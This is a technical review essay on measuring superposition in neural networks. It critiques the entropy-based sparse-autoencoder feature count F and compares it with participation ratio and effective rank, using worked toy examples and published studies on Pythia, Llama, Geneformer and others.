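An algorithm that can choose its inputs has a better chance of recovering the features. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) for functions that are sums of simple responses, each depending on the input along one direction. An algorithm that chooses the inputs and observes the noisy outputs can recover these directions even when there are more of them than dimensions, provided that they meet certain conditions. An SAE, by contrast, usually receives whatever activations the data produce.

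For a trained network, Shi and colleagues propose starting from an independently justified list of features and fixing the layer, the data, the tolerance and the permitted decoders in advance. A packing degree above 1 would then support superposition for the listed features. Showing that it is at most 1 would be harder, because if an attempt to decode the features fails, another permitted decoder might still succeed. The result would also not cover features missing from the list. They found no reported packing degree for any trained network in the literature they surveyed.

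## Whether the exponentiated entropy is a number of neurons

Bereska and colleagues treat F/N = 1 as the boundary of superposition, relying on Shannon's source coding theorem to turn the entropy of the activation masses into a minimum number of neurons.

### What the theorem counts

The theorem is about a source that emits one symbol at a time, such as the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A code replaces each letter with a string of binary digits. If A becomes 0, B becomes 10, C becomes 110 and D becomes 111, the average length is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 digits per letter. By the theorem, no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy, which is 1.36 bits here, but codes for long blocks of letters can come as close to the entropy as we like.

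The exponentiated entropy is 2.56, the number of equally likely letters that would need messages of the same average length. It is therefore the effective size of an alphabet, not a number of neurons. Three on/off neurons have eight joint states, so they can transmit eight equally likely letters, as can one neuron with eight distinguishable levels. Eight neurons are necessary only if every letter must have its own neuron.

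A layer also differs from a source that emits one symbol at a time, because later layers may need the values of all its active features at once. An activation mass is the probability that a unit of activation, drawn at random from the whole dataset, belongs to a particular latent. The entropy therefore measures our uncertainty about which latent a single unit came from.

Suppose a layer represents 100 features with equal activation masses, and its SAE has one latent for each, so F is 100. If exactly one feature is on for each input, always with the value 1, two neurons are enough. The 100 directions can point around a circle, 3.6° apart, and a ReLU with a suitable constant can identify the active one, provided the activations are precise enough. If the features instead vary continuously and independently, the layer needs 100 neurons. F is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on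 which features are active together.

The minimum number of neurons also depends on the decoder and the permitted error. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them, whereas decoders that search for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

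Real-valued features raise a further problem, since writing down an exact real number can take infinitely many digits. Rate-distortion theory addresses this by measuring how much information is needed for a given error. Bereska and colleagues set out two rate-distortion problems in an appendix, one for the layer and one for the SAE. The first rate is the information that the activations carry about the input, and the second is the expected sum of the latents' activations. Neither rate is the entropy of the activation masses, and the appendix doesn't derive F from either problem. Doubling every activation, for example, would double the second rate but leave F unchanged.

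### When F is too low

Suppose a layer represents four features as directions, and the features vary continuously and independently with activation masses of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The layer needs four neurons, although F is 2.56 and the claim therefore implies that three should be enough. With only three neurons, some combination of changes to the four feature values leaves the activations unchanged. Two different sets of values then produce the same activation vector, and no decoder can tell them apart. To avoid interference, the four directions must also be perpendicular.

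Making the small features smaller doesn't make F match the number of neurons needed. With masses of 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, F is 1.02, but the layer needs four neurons to represent all four features exactly. If "without interference" means that the feature directions don't overlap, the minimum number of neurons is the number of features, which is the Hill number of order 0. F is the Hill number of order 1, so even with a perfect dictionary it is too low whenever the masses are unequal.

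The error can be large when some features are much rarer than others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built two artificial datasets in which 3,200 known features share 100 dimensions and about 20 are active at a time. In the first, every feature is active equally often. In the second, the probability of being active ranges from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language models. The features have the same average strength when active, so their masses are proportional to how often they are active. A dictionary that recovered every feature perfectly would give an F of 3,200 for the first dataset and about 880 for the second. F/N would be 32 for the first and about 9 for the second, although both have 32 features per dimension.

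F also doesn't add across blocks of a layer as neuron counts do. Suppose a layer consists of two blocks, each with ten neurons and ten equally active features, one per neuron. The layer needs 20 neurons, and F is 20 if the blocks have equal activation. If we multiply the second block's activations by nine and divide the next layer's weights on them by nine, the network computes the same function. But the blocks now have 10% and 90% of the activation mass, and F falls to 13.8.

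### When F is too high

A ReLU SAE can give an F above the width even if the layer has no superposition. The earlier neuron with the values −1, 0 and 1 needs two latents, one for each sign, because the SAE that Bereska and colleagues use adds no constant to the reconstructed vector. Each latent has half of the activation mass, so F/N = 2. A layer of 512 such neurons, each representing one independent feature, would have an F of 1,024, which is twofold superposition by their definition.

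The count can grow much further on data with no features at all. Suppose the activations of two neurons are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so their joint distribution is round and no direction is special. Let the SAE's dictionary contain evenly spaced directions, and let its encoder always find the latent values that reconstruct the activations exactly with the smallest sum, since the sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum.

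| Directions in the dictionary | Average sum of activations | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.60 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 16 | 8 |

Rotating the plane by one step moves each direction onto the next and leaves the data unchanged, so all the latents have equal masses and F equals the size of the dictionary. The penalty also falls each time the dictionary doubles, because a finer set of directions always has one closer to any given point. Training therefore favors using every available latent, although the gain from each doubling shrinks quickly.

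The same symmetry applies in a layer of any width with round, normally distributed activity. The activity has the same distribution in every direction, so any inequality in the latents' masses comes from how their directions are arranged or from accidents of training. A real SAE has an imperfect encoder, and a strong penalty can switch many of its latents off, so F would probably be smaller than the dictionary size. Real activations are also far from round. The example shows only that F can be large when the data contain no features.

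### Random networks and random directions

Experiments with randomised networks come closest to testing this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The SAEs had 64 latents per neuron, with 32 active on each token. A language model described what activated each of 100 sampled latents, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the tokens that activated it.

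For the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained model's. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores fell nearly to chance. They conclude that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Random copies of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, so this evidence bears less directly on the values of F that Bereska and colleagues calculated for Pythia-70M.

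A random network may still represent features, however. Text has sparse structure, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may preserve it. If the input is a sum of sparse features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features with different directions. An F above N in a random network could therefore be a correct count of features in the text.

They also propose that a random network could create sparse structure, and tested this with an untrained two-layer network. Some inputs were sums of sparse features, and others were normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance. SAEs could reconstruct the feature inputs with much sparser latents than they needed for the noise. After both passed through the network, this difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the outputs of such a network look fairly sparse whatever the input. An SAE could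 then find many latents to use even when the input was pure noise.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on a 2,304-wide layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the dictionary directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. Its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and it did equally well on a test of editing facts in the model. When the random directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 57%.

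Even with fixed random directions, only 0.5% of the latents were dead, meaning active on fewer than one token in a million. Counting the live latents would therefore give about 73,000 "features", or 32 per neuron, for a dictionary that learned no directions. F could be much lower, because a live latent may be active two thousand times less often than the average one. If 1,000 latents had 90% of the activation mass and 72,000 shared the rest, F would be about 2,100, just below the width.

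Interpretability scores, explained variance and the number of live latents don't determine F. A direct test would be to calculate F for a trained network and its random copy, using SAEs with the same settings, and then for an SAE with fixed random directions. If the three values were similar, we could infer little from F about what the network had learned.

### The derivations behind the formula

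As calculated earlier, the optimal activation of a latent is a − λ/2, not the paper's a/λ, where a is the length that the other latents leave unexplained. Increasing an activation z reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(a − z) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. These rates are equal at the optimum, so every active latent has the same marginal contribution to reconstruction, λ, however large its activation. Bereska and colleagues are therefore wrong to interpret the size of the activation as that marginal contribution.

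For the masses themselves, the wrong factor of 1/λ would cancel, but subtracting λ/2 changes the shares. If two latents are always active with a = 1 and a = 0.1, their shares without a penalty are 0.91 and 0.09, and F is 1.36. With λ = 0.1 the activations become 0.95 and 0.05, and F falls to 1.22. The penalty shrinks weak latents proportionally more, so F is too low even if the SAE has found the right directions. (The encoder of an SAE is a single layer and reaches this optimum only approximately.)

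The lengths of the dictionary directions also matter. A latent with activation 1 and a direction of length 1 contributes as much to the rebuilt vector as one with activation 0.1 and a direction of length 10. If these are the only two latents, F is 1.36 instead of 2. Training can produce such differences because a longer direction with a smaller activation gives the same reconstruction for a lower penalty. Heap and colleagues prevent this in their small SAEs by rescaling every direction to length 1 before each training step. Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which stops training from freely shrinking one while growing the other but doesn't fix the lengths. Anyone who calculates F from a published SAE should first multiply each activation by the length of its direction.

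Their other argument is that entropy is the only measure with the properties a feature count should have. One of these is that adding a feature always raises the count, but F can fall when a latent is added. Two latents with summed activations of 1 and 1 have an F of 2. Adding a third with a summed activation of 98 makes the shares 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and F drops to 1.12. A new latent raises F only if its share is not too large. The increase is greatest, exactly 1, when the new share is 1/(F + 1), where F is the value before the addition. In this example, F falls below 2 if the new latent takes more than about 77% of the total.

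Unlike the logarithms of the other Hill numbers, Shannon entropy obeys a grouping rule. If we sort the shares into groups, the total entropy equals the entropy of the group shares plus the average entropy within the groups, weighted by the group shares. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with the last two as one group, the total entropy is ln 2 + 0.5 ln 2 = 1.04. The logarithm of the participation ratio is 0.98, while the grouping rule would again give 1.04. This is a good reason to prefer entropy for breaking uncertainty down by group, but it has no obvious connection with how many neurons a layer needs.

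Additivity, another of the listed properties, counts against reading F as a number of neurons. Entropy adds when we choose one item from each of two independent lists. If each list has ten equally likely items, the entropies add up to ln 100, so the exponentiated entropy is 100, the number of possible pairs. But two independent groups of ten features need at most 20 neurons.

### F as a proxy

Bereska and colleagues anticipate some of these objections when they recommend F for comparisons and describe it as an effective alphabet size. They also list conditions in which it should work best, including sparse activity, accurate reconstruction and features of balanced importance. When importance is balanced, the masses are nearly equal, so F is close to the number of active latents. This may be why F matched the number of neurons so well in the small sequence-reversal and sorting networks. In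 Pythia-70M, by contrast, the masses follow a power law.

Using F only for comparisons avoids the claim about a minimum number of neurons, which the paper still repeats in its conclusion. But even in comparisons, F depends on both the number of latents and the evenness of their masses. A drop in F during training could mean that the network lost features, or that it kept them all and a few became much more active. Reporting the number of live latents and the participation ratio of the masses alongside F would help distinguish these explanations.

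A weaker version of the claim holds. If each latent matches exactly one feature and no two latents match the same one, F can't exceed the number of features, so an F above N means the layer represents more features than it has neurons. An F below N is inconclusive, because rare features add little to F. If features can be positive or negative and each takes two latents, the threshold becomes 2N.

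Both published values for the MLP in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, 11 and 20 effective features per neuron, are well above that threshold. The weak point is therefore the assumption that each latent matches one feature. A layer with one feature per neuron would also have F/N = 11 if the SAE had split every feature evenly into 11 latents. Makelov and colleagues found one property of the prompt spread over at least ten latents in GPT-2 small, so a single feature can split on this scale, but their result doesn't show that most features do.

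## How far the counts diverge on the same activations

For a small layer whose features we know, we can calculate every count by hand and explain each difference. Trained networks add complications, such as a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variance.

### An uneven pentagon

Two neurons represent five independent features, whose directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When the features are equally active, every spectral count is 2 and F is 5. Suppose instead that feature 1 fires ten times as often as each of the others. Each feature is rare and has the value 1 when it is on, so its variance is close to the probability that it is on.

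In units of a rarer feature's variance, the five features have variances 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The covariance matrix is that of the even pentagon, which is 2.5 times the identity matrix, plus a variance of 9 along feature 1's direction. Its eigenvalues are therefore 11.5 and 2.5, and the participation ratio (PR) is 14²/(11.5² + 2.5²) = 1.42.

To calculate F, suppose an SAE has one latent for each feature and recovers its value exactly. The activation masses are 10/14 for feature 1 and 1/14 for each of the others. Their entropy is 0.99, so F is 2.70.

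In a second version of the example, feature 1 fires only as often as the others, but its value when it fires is √10 (about 3.16). Its variance is still ten times theirs, so the covariance matrix and all the spectral counts stay the same. The activation masses are now 0.44 for feature 1 and 0.14 for each of the others, and F is 4.31.

| Count | Feature 1 ten times as frequent | Feature 1 3.16 times as strong |
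|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Participation ratio of activation masses | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| F | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Participation ratio of squared feature lengths | 5 | 5 |

The layer represents five features in both versions, but only the count from the feature lengths is 5. That count also depends on how we describe the features. We could say instead that the strong feature has the value 1 and a direction of length 3.16. The activations would be identical, but the PR of the squared lengths would fall to 1.9. In a toy network, the experimenter fixes the range of the feature values, which also fixes the lengths.

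In the first version, whether the layer appears to be in superposition also depends on the formula used for the latents. The entropy of the activation masses gives 2.7 features in two neurons, while their participation ratio gives 1.9.

### Where the gaps come from

How far F falls below 5 depends on whether a feature dominates by frequency or by strength. A feature's activation mass is proportional to its frequency times its value, while a rare feature's variance is roughly its frequency times its value squared. Making feature 1 ten times as frequent therefore multiplies both by ten. Making it 3.16 times as strong also multiplies the variance by ten, but the mass by only 3.16.

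If we calculate the exponentiated entropy from the five feature variances instead of the masses, it is 2.7 in both versions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a very similar measure of how diversely an SAE uses its latents: the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z has one row per input and one column per latent. When features are rare and independent, two latents are seldom active together, so this matrix is almost diagonal, and its eigenvalues are proportional to 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Its effective rank is therefore also 2.7 for both versions of the pentagon, although F differs between them.

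The eigenvalue form of the effective rank applies the same entropy to the layer's own covariance and gives only 1.6. This count is lower because the covariance has two eigenvalues for five features, so each eigenvalue combines variance from several features. The larger eigenvalue, 11.5, contains 10 from feature 1 and 1.5 from the other four, whose directions partly overlap with feature 1's. The smaller one contains the other four features' remaining variance, 2.5.

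Because of merging, one layer can have a lower PR but a higher F than another. Two perpendicular, equally active features in two neurons give a PR of 2 and an F of 2, while the uneven pentagon has a PR of 1.4 and an F of 2.7. If a network changed from the first arrangement to the second during training, a researcher could correctly report either a loss of dimensions or a gain of features.

The last gap, from 1.6 down to 1.4, comes from the order of the effective number, and it is small because there are only two eigenvalues. Clark and colleagues consider the PR and the entropy of the eigenvalues similar measures of dimensionality. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the two often rise and fall together, but warn that they can differ quantitatively when the spectrum has a heavy tail, meaning many weak directions that together hold a lot of variance. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode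 Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which examines how SAE latents affect a model's later computation, uses an effective rank as a safeguard to help distinguish a spectrum with a few strong directions from one with a single strong direction and a long tail.

The gap can be large in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and its kth largest singular value is proportional to 1/k^0.35, a fairly gentle decline. The singular-value form of the effective rank is about 3,700, or 90% of the width. The eigenvalue form is about 1,960, or 48%, and the PR is about 470, or 11%. A paper could therefore describe the same layer as nearly full or nearly empty, depending on which measure it reported.

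The gap between the PR and a plain count of active neurons can also be informative. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents with 64 active neurons in the same layer. The PR of the layer's activity was about 11 in expert agents and about 31 in agents whose learning had got stuck. Estimates from 30 evaluation episodes could be off by up to 5, much less than the difference between the two groups.

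### Massive activations

In many language models, a few neurons take extremely large values at a few token positions. These massive activations are often almost independent of the text, and earlier work connects them to attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single principal direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream at the middle layers of ten language models, measured on Wikipedia text.

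This nearly determines the PR, which is at most 1/w², where w is the largest share of the variance. The two forms of the effective rank are highest when all the other directions share the remaining variance equally. The table shows the resulting limits for three of the models.

| Model | Width | Largest share of variance | Highest possible PR | Highest possible effective rank, eigenvalue form | Highest possible effective rank, singular-value form |
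|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 97.0% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 390 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.9% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2,800 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 70.0% | 2.0 | 21 | 3,300 |

The PR is therefore close to 1 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B even if thousands of other directions carry information that the model uses. The singular-value form is much less sensitive. In GPT-2 its value could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 390, depending on how the remaining 3% of the variance is spread.

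For comparison, Oskin measured a PR of roughly 10 in the middle layers of models the size of GPT-2. The two studies used separately trained models and different text, so the difference has no single obvious cause. But a few tokens can produce a gap this large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first position of each text. When Delisle and Tan excluded that position, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3%. If no other direction then accounts for more than 3%, the PR is at least 33. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion left the share at 99.7%.

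The dominance of the first principal direction also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers, this direction held 93% to 94% of the variance in layers 3 and 12 but only 11% in the last layer. These shares imply a PR of at most about 1.2 in the two earlier layers and between 9 and 83 in the last one. Oskin also found a sharp rise at the last layer. The first direction also dominated in the vision transformer DINOv2, where it held 96% of the variance of the image-patch activations. Giving the model extra tokens called registers, in which it can store intermediate results, reduced this to about 4%.

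### What massive activations do to a dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction exactly with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. Delisle and Tan's main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent activations for each token (64 in this case) and do not penalize their size, so training does not favor the single latent.

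In each of the ten models, between 38 and 106 latents jointly rebuilt the dominant direction. These latents, called tiles, made up about 1% of the live ones and almost never reappeared when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. Tiles also dominated the latents that worsened the model's predictions most when switched off. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 such latents had no match in another run, while 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had none.

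F depends on how many latents reconstruct the dominant direction. Suppose one token in a hundred has an activation vector 57 times as long as the others, always in the same direction, and the rest of the activity is spread over many directions. The long vectors then account for 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, but only about 36% of the activation mass if the total activation of the latents is proportional to the length of the vector. Suppose also that 2,000 latents share the remaining mass equally, so that F would be 2,000 without the long vectors. With them, F is about 240 if one latent reconstructs the dominant direction and about 1,130 if 70 latents share it equally. The PR is about 1.1 in both cases.

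Massive activations reduce F much less than the participation ratio, because F uses magnitudes instead of squares. But unlike the participation ratio, which depends only on the activations, F also depends on an arbitrary choice made during the sparse autoencoder's training.

A penalty on the sum of the latent activations, like the one Bereska and colleagues use, makes the choice less arbitrary. A latent that points only partly along the dominant direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount, so the penalty favours well-aligned latents. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's SAE, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The dominant direction was still spread over more than one latent, and the number of partially aligned latents grew from 65 to 1,307, although many more of them recurred between runs. Delisle and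 Tan did not study F, so the effect of the penalty on it remains unknown.

Massive activations also make a poor dictionary look accurate. The unexplained share of the total variance is an average over directions, weighted by their variance. If the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction holds a share w of the total variance, the unexplained share outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor was about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, the usual check on its quality, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An F from this dictionary would describe that incomplete reconstruction.

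Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. This lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Only 44% to 68% of all live latents had a match, so the remedy did not make the dictionary as a whole stable.

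### The low rank of attention outputs

A spectral count can also predict how well an SAE will train. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, calculated the singular-value form of the effective rank for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They used 10 million activation vectors for each, from models in the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for the attention outputs and about 90% for the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

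The 90% figure is higher than Delisle and Tan's results allow, which limit the singular-value form to about 2,800 of 4,096 dimensions, or 68%, in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies measured different sets of activations. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean, because rare outliers inflate the variance along certain directions. This probably removed the massive activations, which most strongly shape the spectrum of the full residual stream, so the 90% does not describe the residual stream as a whole.

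Wang and colleagues also measured how many directions the model needs to predict well. They removed an activation's singular components, restored the largest ones step by step, and recorded how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Recovering 99% of it took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The figure for attention outputs is below their effective rank, so about a third of the dimensions that the effective rank counts do little for the model's predictions.

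They trace much of the low rank to the matrix that maps the combined outputs of the attention heads into the residual stream. The heads' outputs together have only as many dimensions as the residual stream, so any overlap between the subspaces the heads write to leaves some directions almost unused.

Low effective rank can leave some of an SAE's latents inactive, because training starts from random directions, many of which lie largely outside the region that the activations fill. In a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents, meaning latents that never fired in 10 million tokens. This correlation alone does not show that low rank was the cause, but Wang and colleagues also confined the initial directions to the span of the leading singular vectors. Combined with a different optimiser, this cut the share of dead latents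 from 87% to less than 1% in an SAE with a million latents, trained on attention outputs.

The number of live latents increased more than sevenfold while the activations stayed the same. This affects how to interpret Bereska and colleagues' finding that attention outputs have the lowest F in Pythia-70M. Attention may represent fewer features, but an SAE trained on low-rank activations may also have more dead latents, which would lower F. If the spectrum influences both kinds of count, their agreement is weaker evidence.

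### Effective rank before and after a dictionary

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, calculated the effective rank of both a network's activations and an SAE's latents. They trained an image network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from healthy people and from patients with Parkinson's disease, then trained SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 latents on a 512-channel layer. At a fixed sparsity penalty, the latent activations had a higher effective rank than the original layer, and their effective rank kept rising with the number of latents.

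They interpret this rise as quantitatively demonstrating that the SAE separates concepts the network had packed into overlapping directions. That may be so, but an SAE can raise the effective rank even when there are no concepts to separate. For example, the single neuron with values −1, 0 and 1 has an effective rank of 1, while its two ReLU latents have 1.75 (by the eigenvalue form). Larger dictionaries also raise the maximum possible count and reconstruct more of the activity. As the dictionary grew from 1,024 to 8,192 latents, the unexplained share of the variance fell from 0.73 to 0.30, so part of the rise in effective rank could come from activity that the smaller SAEs missed. Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

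The effective rank of the latents also differs from the number in use. The dictionary with 8,192 latents had fewer live latents than the one with 4,096 (3,733 versus 3,970), but its effective rank was higher.

Park and colleagues get better support from a test that doesn't use the spectrum. They predicted the rate of cell death in each image, which the network had never seen in training. For neurons with one of the Parkinson's mutations, predictions from the original layer explained 28.8% of the variance, and predictions from the largest SAE explained 34.5%. This suggests that the latents make some information easier to read linearly, but the test doesn't measure how many features there are.

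### Latents and singular directions in Geneformer

We can also compare a dictionary with a spectrum by checking whether they yield the same directions. Kendiukhov (2026) did this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* for Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE with 4,608 latents on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, which have width 1,152, and found 82,525 live latents in total.

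Kendiukhov checked whether each latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 singular vectors of the same layer. Only 189 of the 82,525 latents (0.2%) did. The number fell from 41 in the first layer to between 2 and 5 in most of the later ones. Kendiukhov interprets the remaining 99.8% as evidence of superposition.

The comparison covers only 50 of up to 1,152 singular vectors, so a latent that matched the 51st would count as unaligned. So would a latent whose direction was an equal mixture of three of the top 50, because its cosine with each would be 0.58, even though it lay within their span. The test therefore shows that the SAE and the singular vectors use different axes, but it provides little evidence about whether the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

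The SAEs explained 77% to 85% of the variance and the 50 singular vectors only 31% to 38%, but this comparison is also uneven. Each SAE could choose a different 32 of its 4,608 latents for every token, while the singular vectors were the same for all tokens. Delisle and Tan made a closer comparison in their language models by choosing the 64 best principal components for each token. Their SAEs still reconstructed the activity outside the dominant direction more accurately, so a dictionary does have an advantage, at least in those models.

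Kendiukhov also found that 52.5% of the unaligned latents had links to known processes or pathways in biological databases, compared with 14.3% of the 189 aligned ones. This biological content is a reason to study the latents, but it doesn't show how many distinct features they represent.

Kendiukhov miscalculates the amount of superposition in Geneformer by dividing the number of latents in all 18 layers by the width of one layer. The paper reports at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression ratio of more than 70, but each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions. The ratio should use either one layer's latents or all the layers' dimensions.

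| Latents | Dimensions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 82,525 (18 layers) | 1,152 (one layer) | 71.6 |
| 4,585 (average per layer) | 1,152 (one layer) | 4.0 |
| 82,525 (18 layers) | 20,736 (18 layers) | 4.0 |

The corrected ratio of 4 still doesn't measure superposition, because Kendiukhov gave every dictionary four times as many latents as the layer had neurons. With 99.5% of the latents live, the ratio had to be close to 4. The second model in the study, scGPT, has 12 layers of width 512 and 24,527 live latents, which also gives 4.0 live latents per neuron. A dictionary eight times the width might have given a ratio near 8.

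In each layer, F would be lower than the number of live latents unless they all had equal masses, but we can't calculate how much lower from Kendiukhov's figures.

### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published study appears to report the PR, the effective rank and F for the same activations. Bereska and colleagues discussed the PR and the effective rank when they introduced F, objecting that these measures count significant dimensions without directly measuring how many features share each neuron. However, they didn't compare F with either measure in their experiments. Park and colleagues measured the effective rank on both sides of an SAE but didn't calculate F, and Kendiukhov compared directions instead of counts.

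Pythia-70M would be a convenient place to start because its SAEs are public, and the spectral counts need only the covariance of the same activations. The two published values of F for the MLP output in layer 1 are 5,600 and about 10,000. The PR there cannot exceed 512, so F is at least about eleven times as large. The gap could be much wider if a few directions account for most of that layer's variance.

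## How sampling, dictionary settings and preprocessing move the counts

To measure the PR, the effective rank and F on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a researcher has to choose how many texts to run, which tokens to keep, whether to subtract each neuron's mean and which sparse autoencoder (SAE) to use. Each choice changes at least one of the counts, sometimes by more than switching formulas would.

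### Too few inputs lower the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues show that a PR calculated from a sample tends to be too low. For P inputs and Q neurons, the average result satisfies approximately

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

where PR(true) is the value for infinitely many inputs and neurons. The terms add up like electrical resistances in parallel, so the measured PR is lower than P, Q and the true PR. The approximation requires all three to be large, the activation vectors to have similar lengths, and the neurons to be about equally active overall.

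In an artificial network we can record every neuron, so the layer's own PR already includes the 1/Q term, and only the inputs are sampled. If a layer's own PR is 100, the PR measured on 483 inputs is 1/(1/483 + 1/100), or about 83, and the PR measured on 48 inputs is about 32.

| Layer's own PR | 48 inputs | 483 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 32 | 83 | 99 |
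| 500 | 44 | 246 | 476 |

With 48 inputs, the measured participation ratio (PR) of a layer whose true PR is 500 is only about a third higher than that of a layer whose true PR is 100. The layers stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink. Measuring PR to within 5% of its true value takes about 19 inputs per unit of PR, or 190 inputs for a PR of 10 and 9,500 for a PR of 500.

The bias arises because the usual calculation compares each input with itself. If a_i is the activation vector for input i, after subtracting the average vector, then

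PR = (Σ_i ‖a_i‖²)² / Σ_{i,j} (a_i·a_j)².

Suppose a layer has 100 independent neurons, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, so its true PR is 100. The dot product of any input's activation vector with itself is 100, which squares to 10,000. The squared dot product of two different inputs' vectors averages 100. With ten inputs, the denominator of the PR has 90 terms that average 100 and ten self-comparisons of 10,000 each, for a total of about 109,000. The self-comparisons contribute about 92% of that total. The numerator is (10 × 100)² = 1,000,000, so the measured PR is about 9.2.

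Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different inputs. In this example, the average of ‖a_i‖²‖a_j‖² over these pairs is 10,000 and the average of (a_i·a_j)² is about 100, so their ratio is about 100, which is the correct value.

With real data, the average vector also has to be estimated from the sample. Chun and colleagues expand the subtraction of this average into products that involve up to four inputs, and average each product over sets of different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator are then correct on average, but their ratio keeps a small bias because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The calculation scales with data size as the ordinary one does, since a sum over different inputs is an ordinary sum minus the terms in which an input repeats.

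The effective sample size in language data is smaller than the number of inputs, P, for two reasons. First, activation vectors differ in length. Chun and colleagues show that P should then be multiplied by the effective fraction of inputs with large activation vectors, which is the PR of the squared lengths, divided by P. If one input in ten has a vector three times as long as the rest, this fraction is 0.36, so 483 inputs produce as much bias as 174 with equal lengths, and a layer with a true PR of 100 has a measured PR of about 63. Second, the formula assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same text are related, so ten thousand tokens from 100 texts cover less of a layer's activity than ten thousand tokens from separate texts.

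### Tests of the corrected estimate

The true dimension in Chun and colleagues' simulation was 50. The corrected estimate stayed close to this, with a very small bias only in the smallest samples, whereas the uncorrected PR should be about 29 for 200 inputs and 100 neurons.

Chun and colleagues also used four sets of recordings of brain responses to natural images: calcium imaging of the primary visual cortex in mice, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and fMRI scans of the human inferior temporal cortex. Nobody knows the true PR of these areas, so they tested how much each estimate changed when they discarded some of the images or recording units. The fully corrected estimate changed least in all four datasets. A version that corrected only for the choice of images stayed stable as the number of images varied but not as the number of neurons did. A stable estimate could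 still be wrong, so the simulation is better evidence of accuracy.

The test on Llama 3 used the same 483 sentences in nine languages. Chun and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each sentence, calculated the PR for each language separately and averaged the results. Each layer has far more neurons than the test had inputs, and correcting only for the limited number of inputs was enough.

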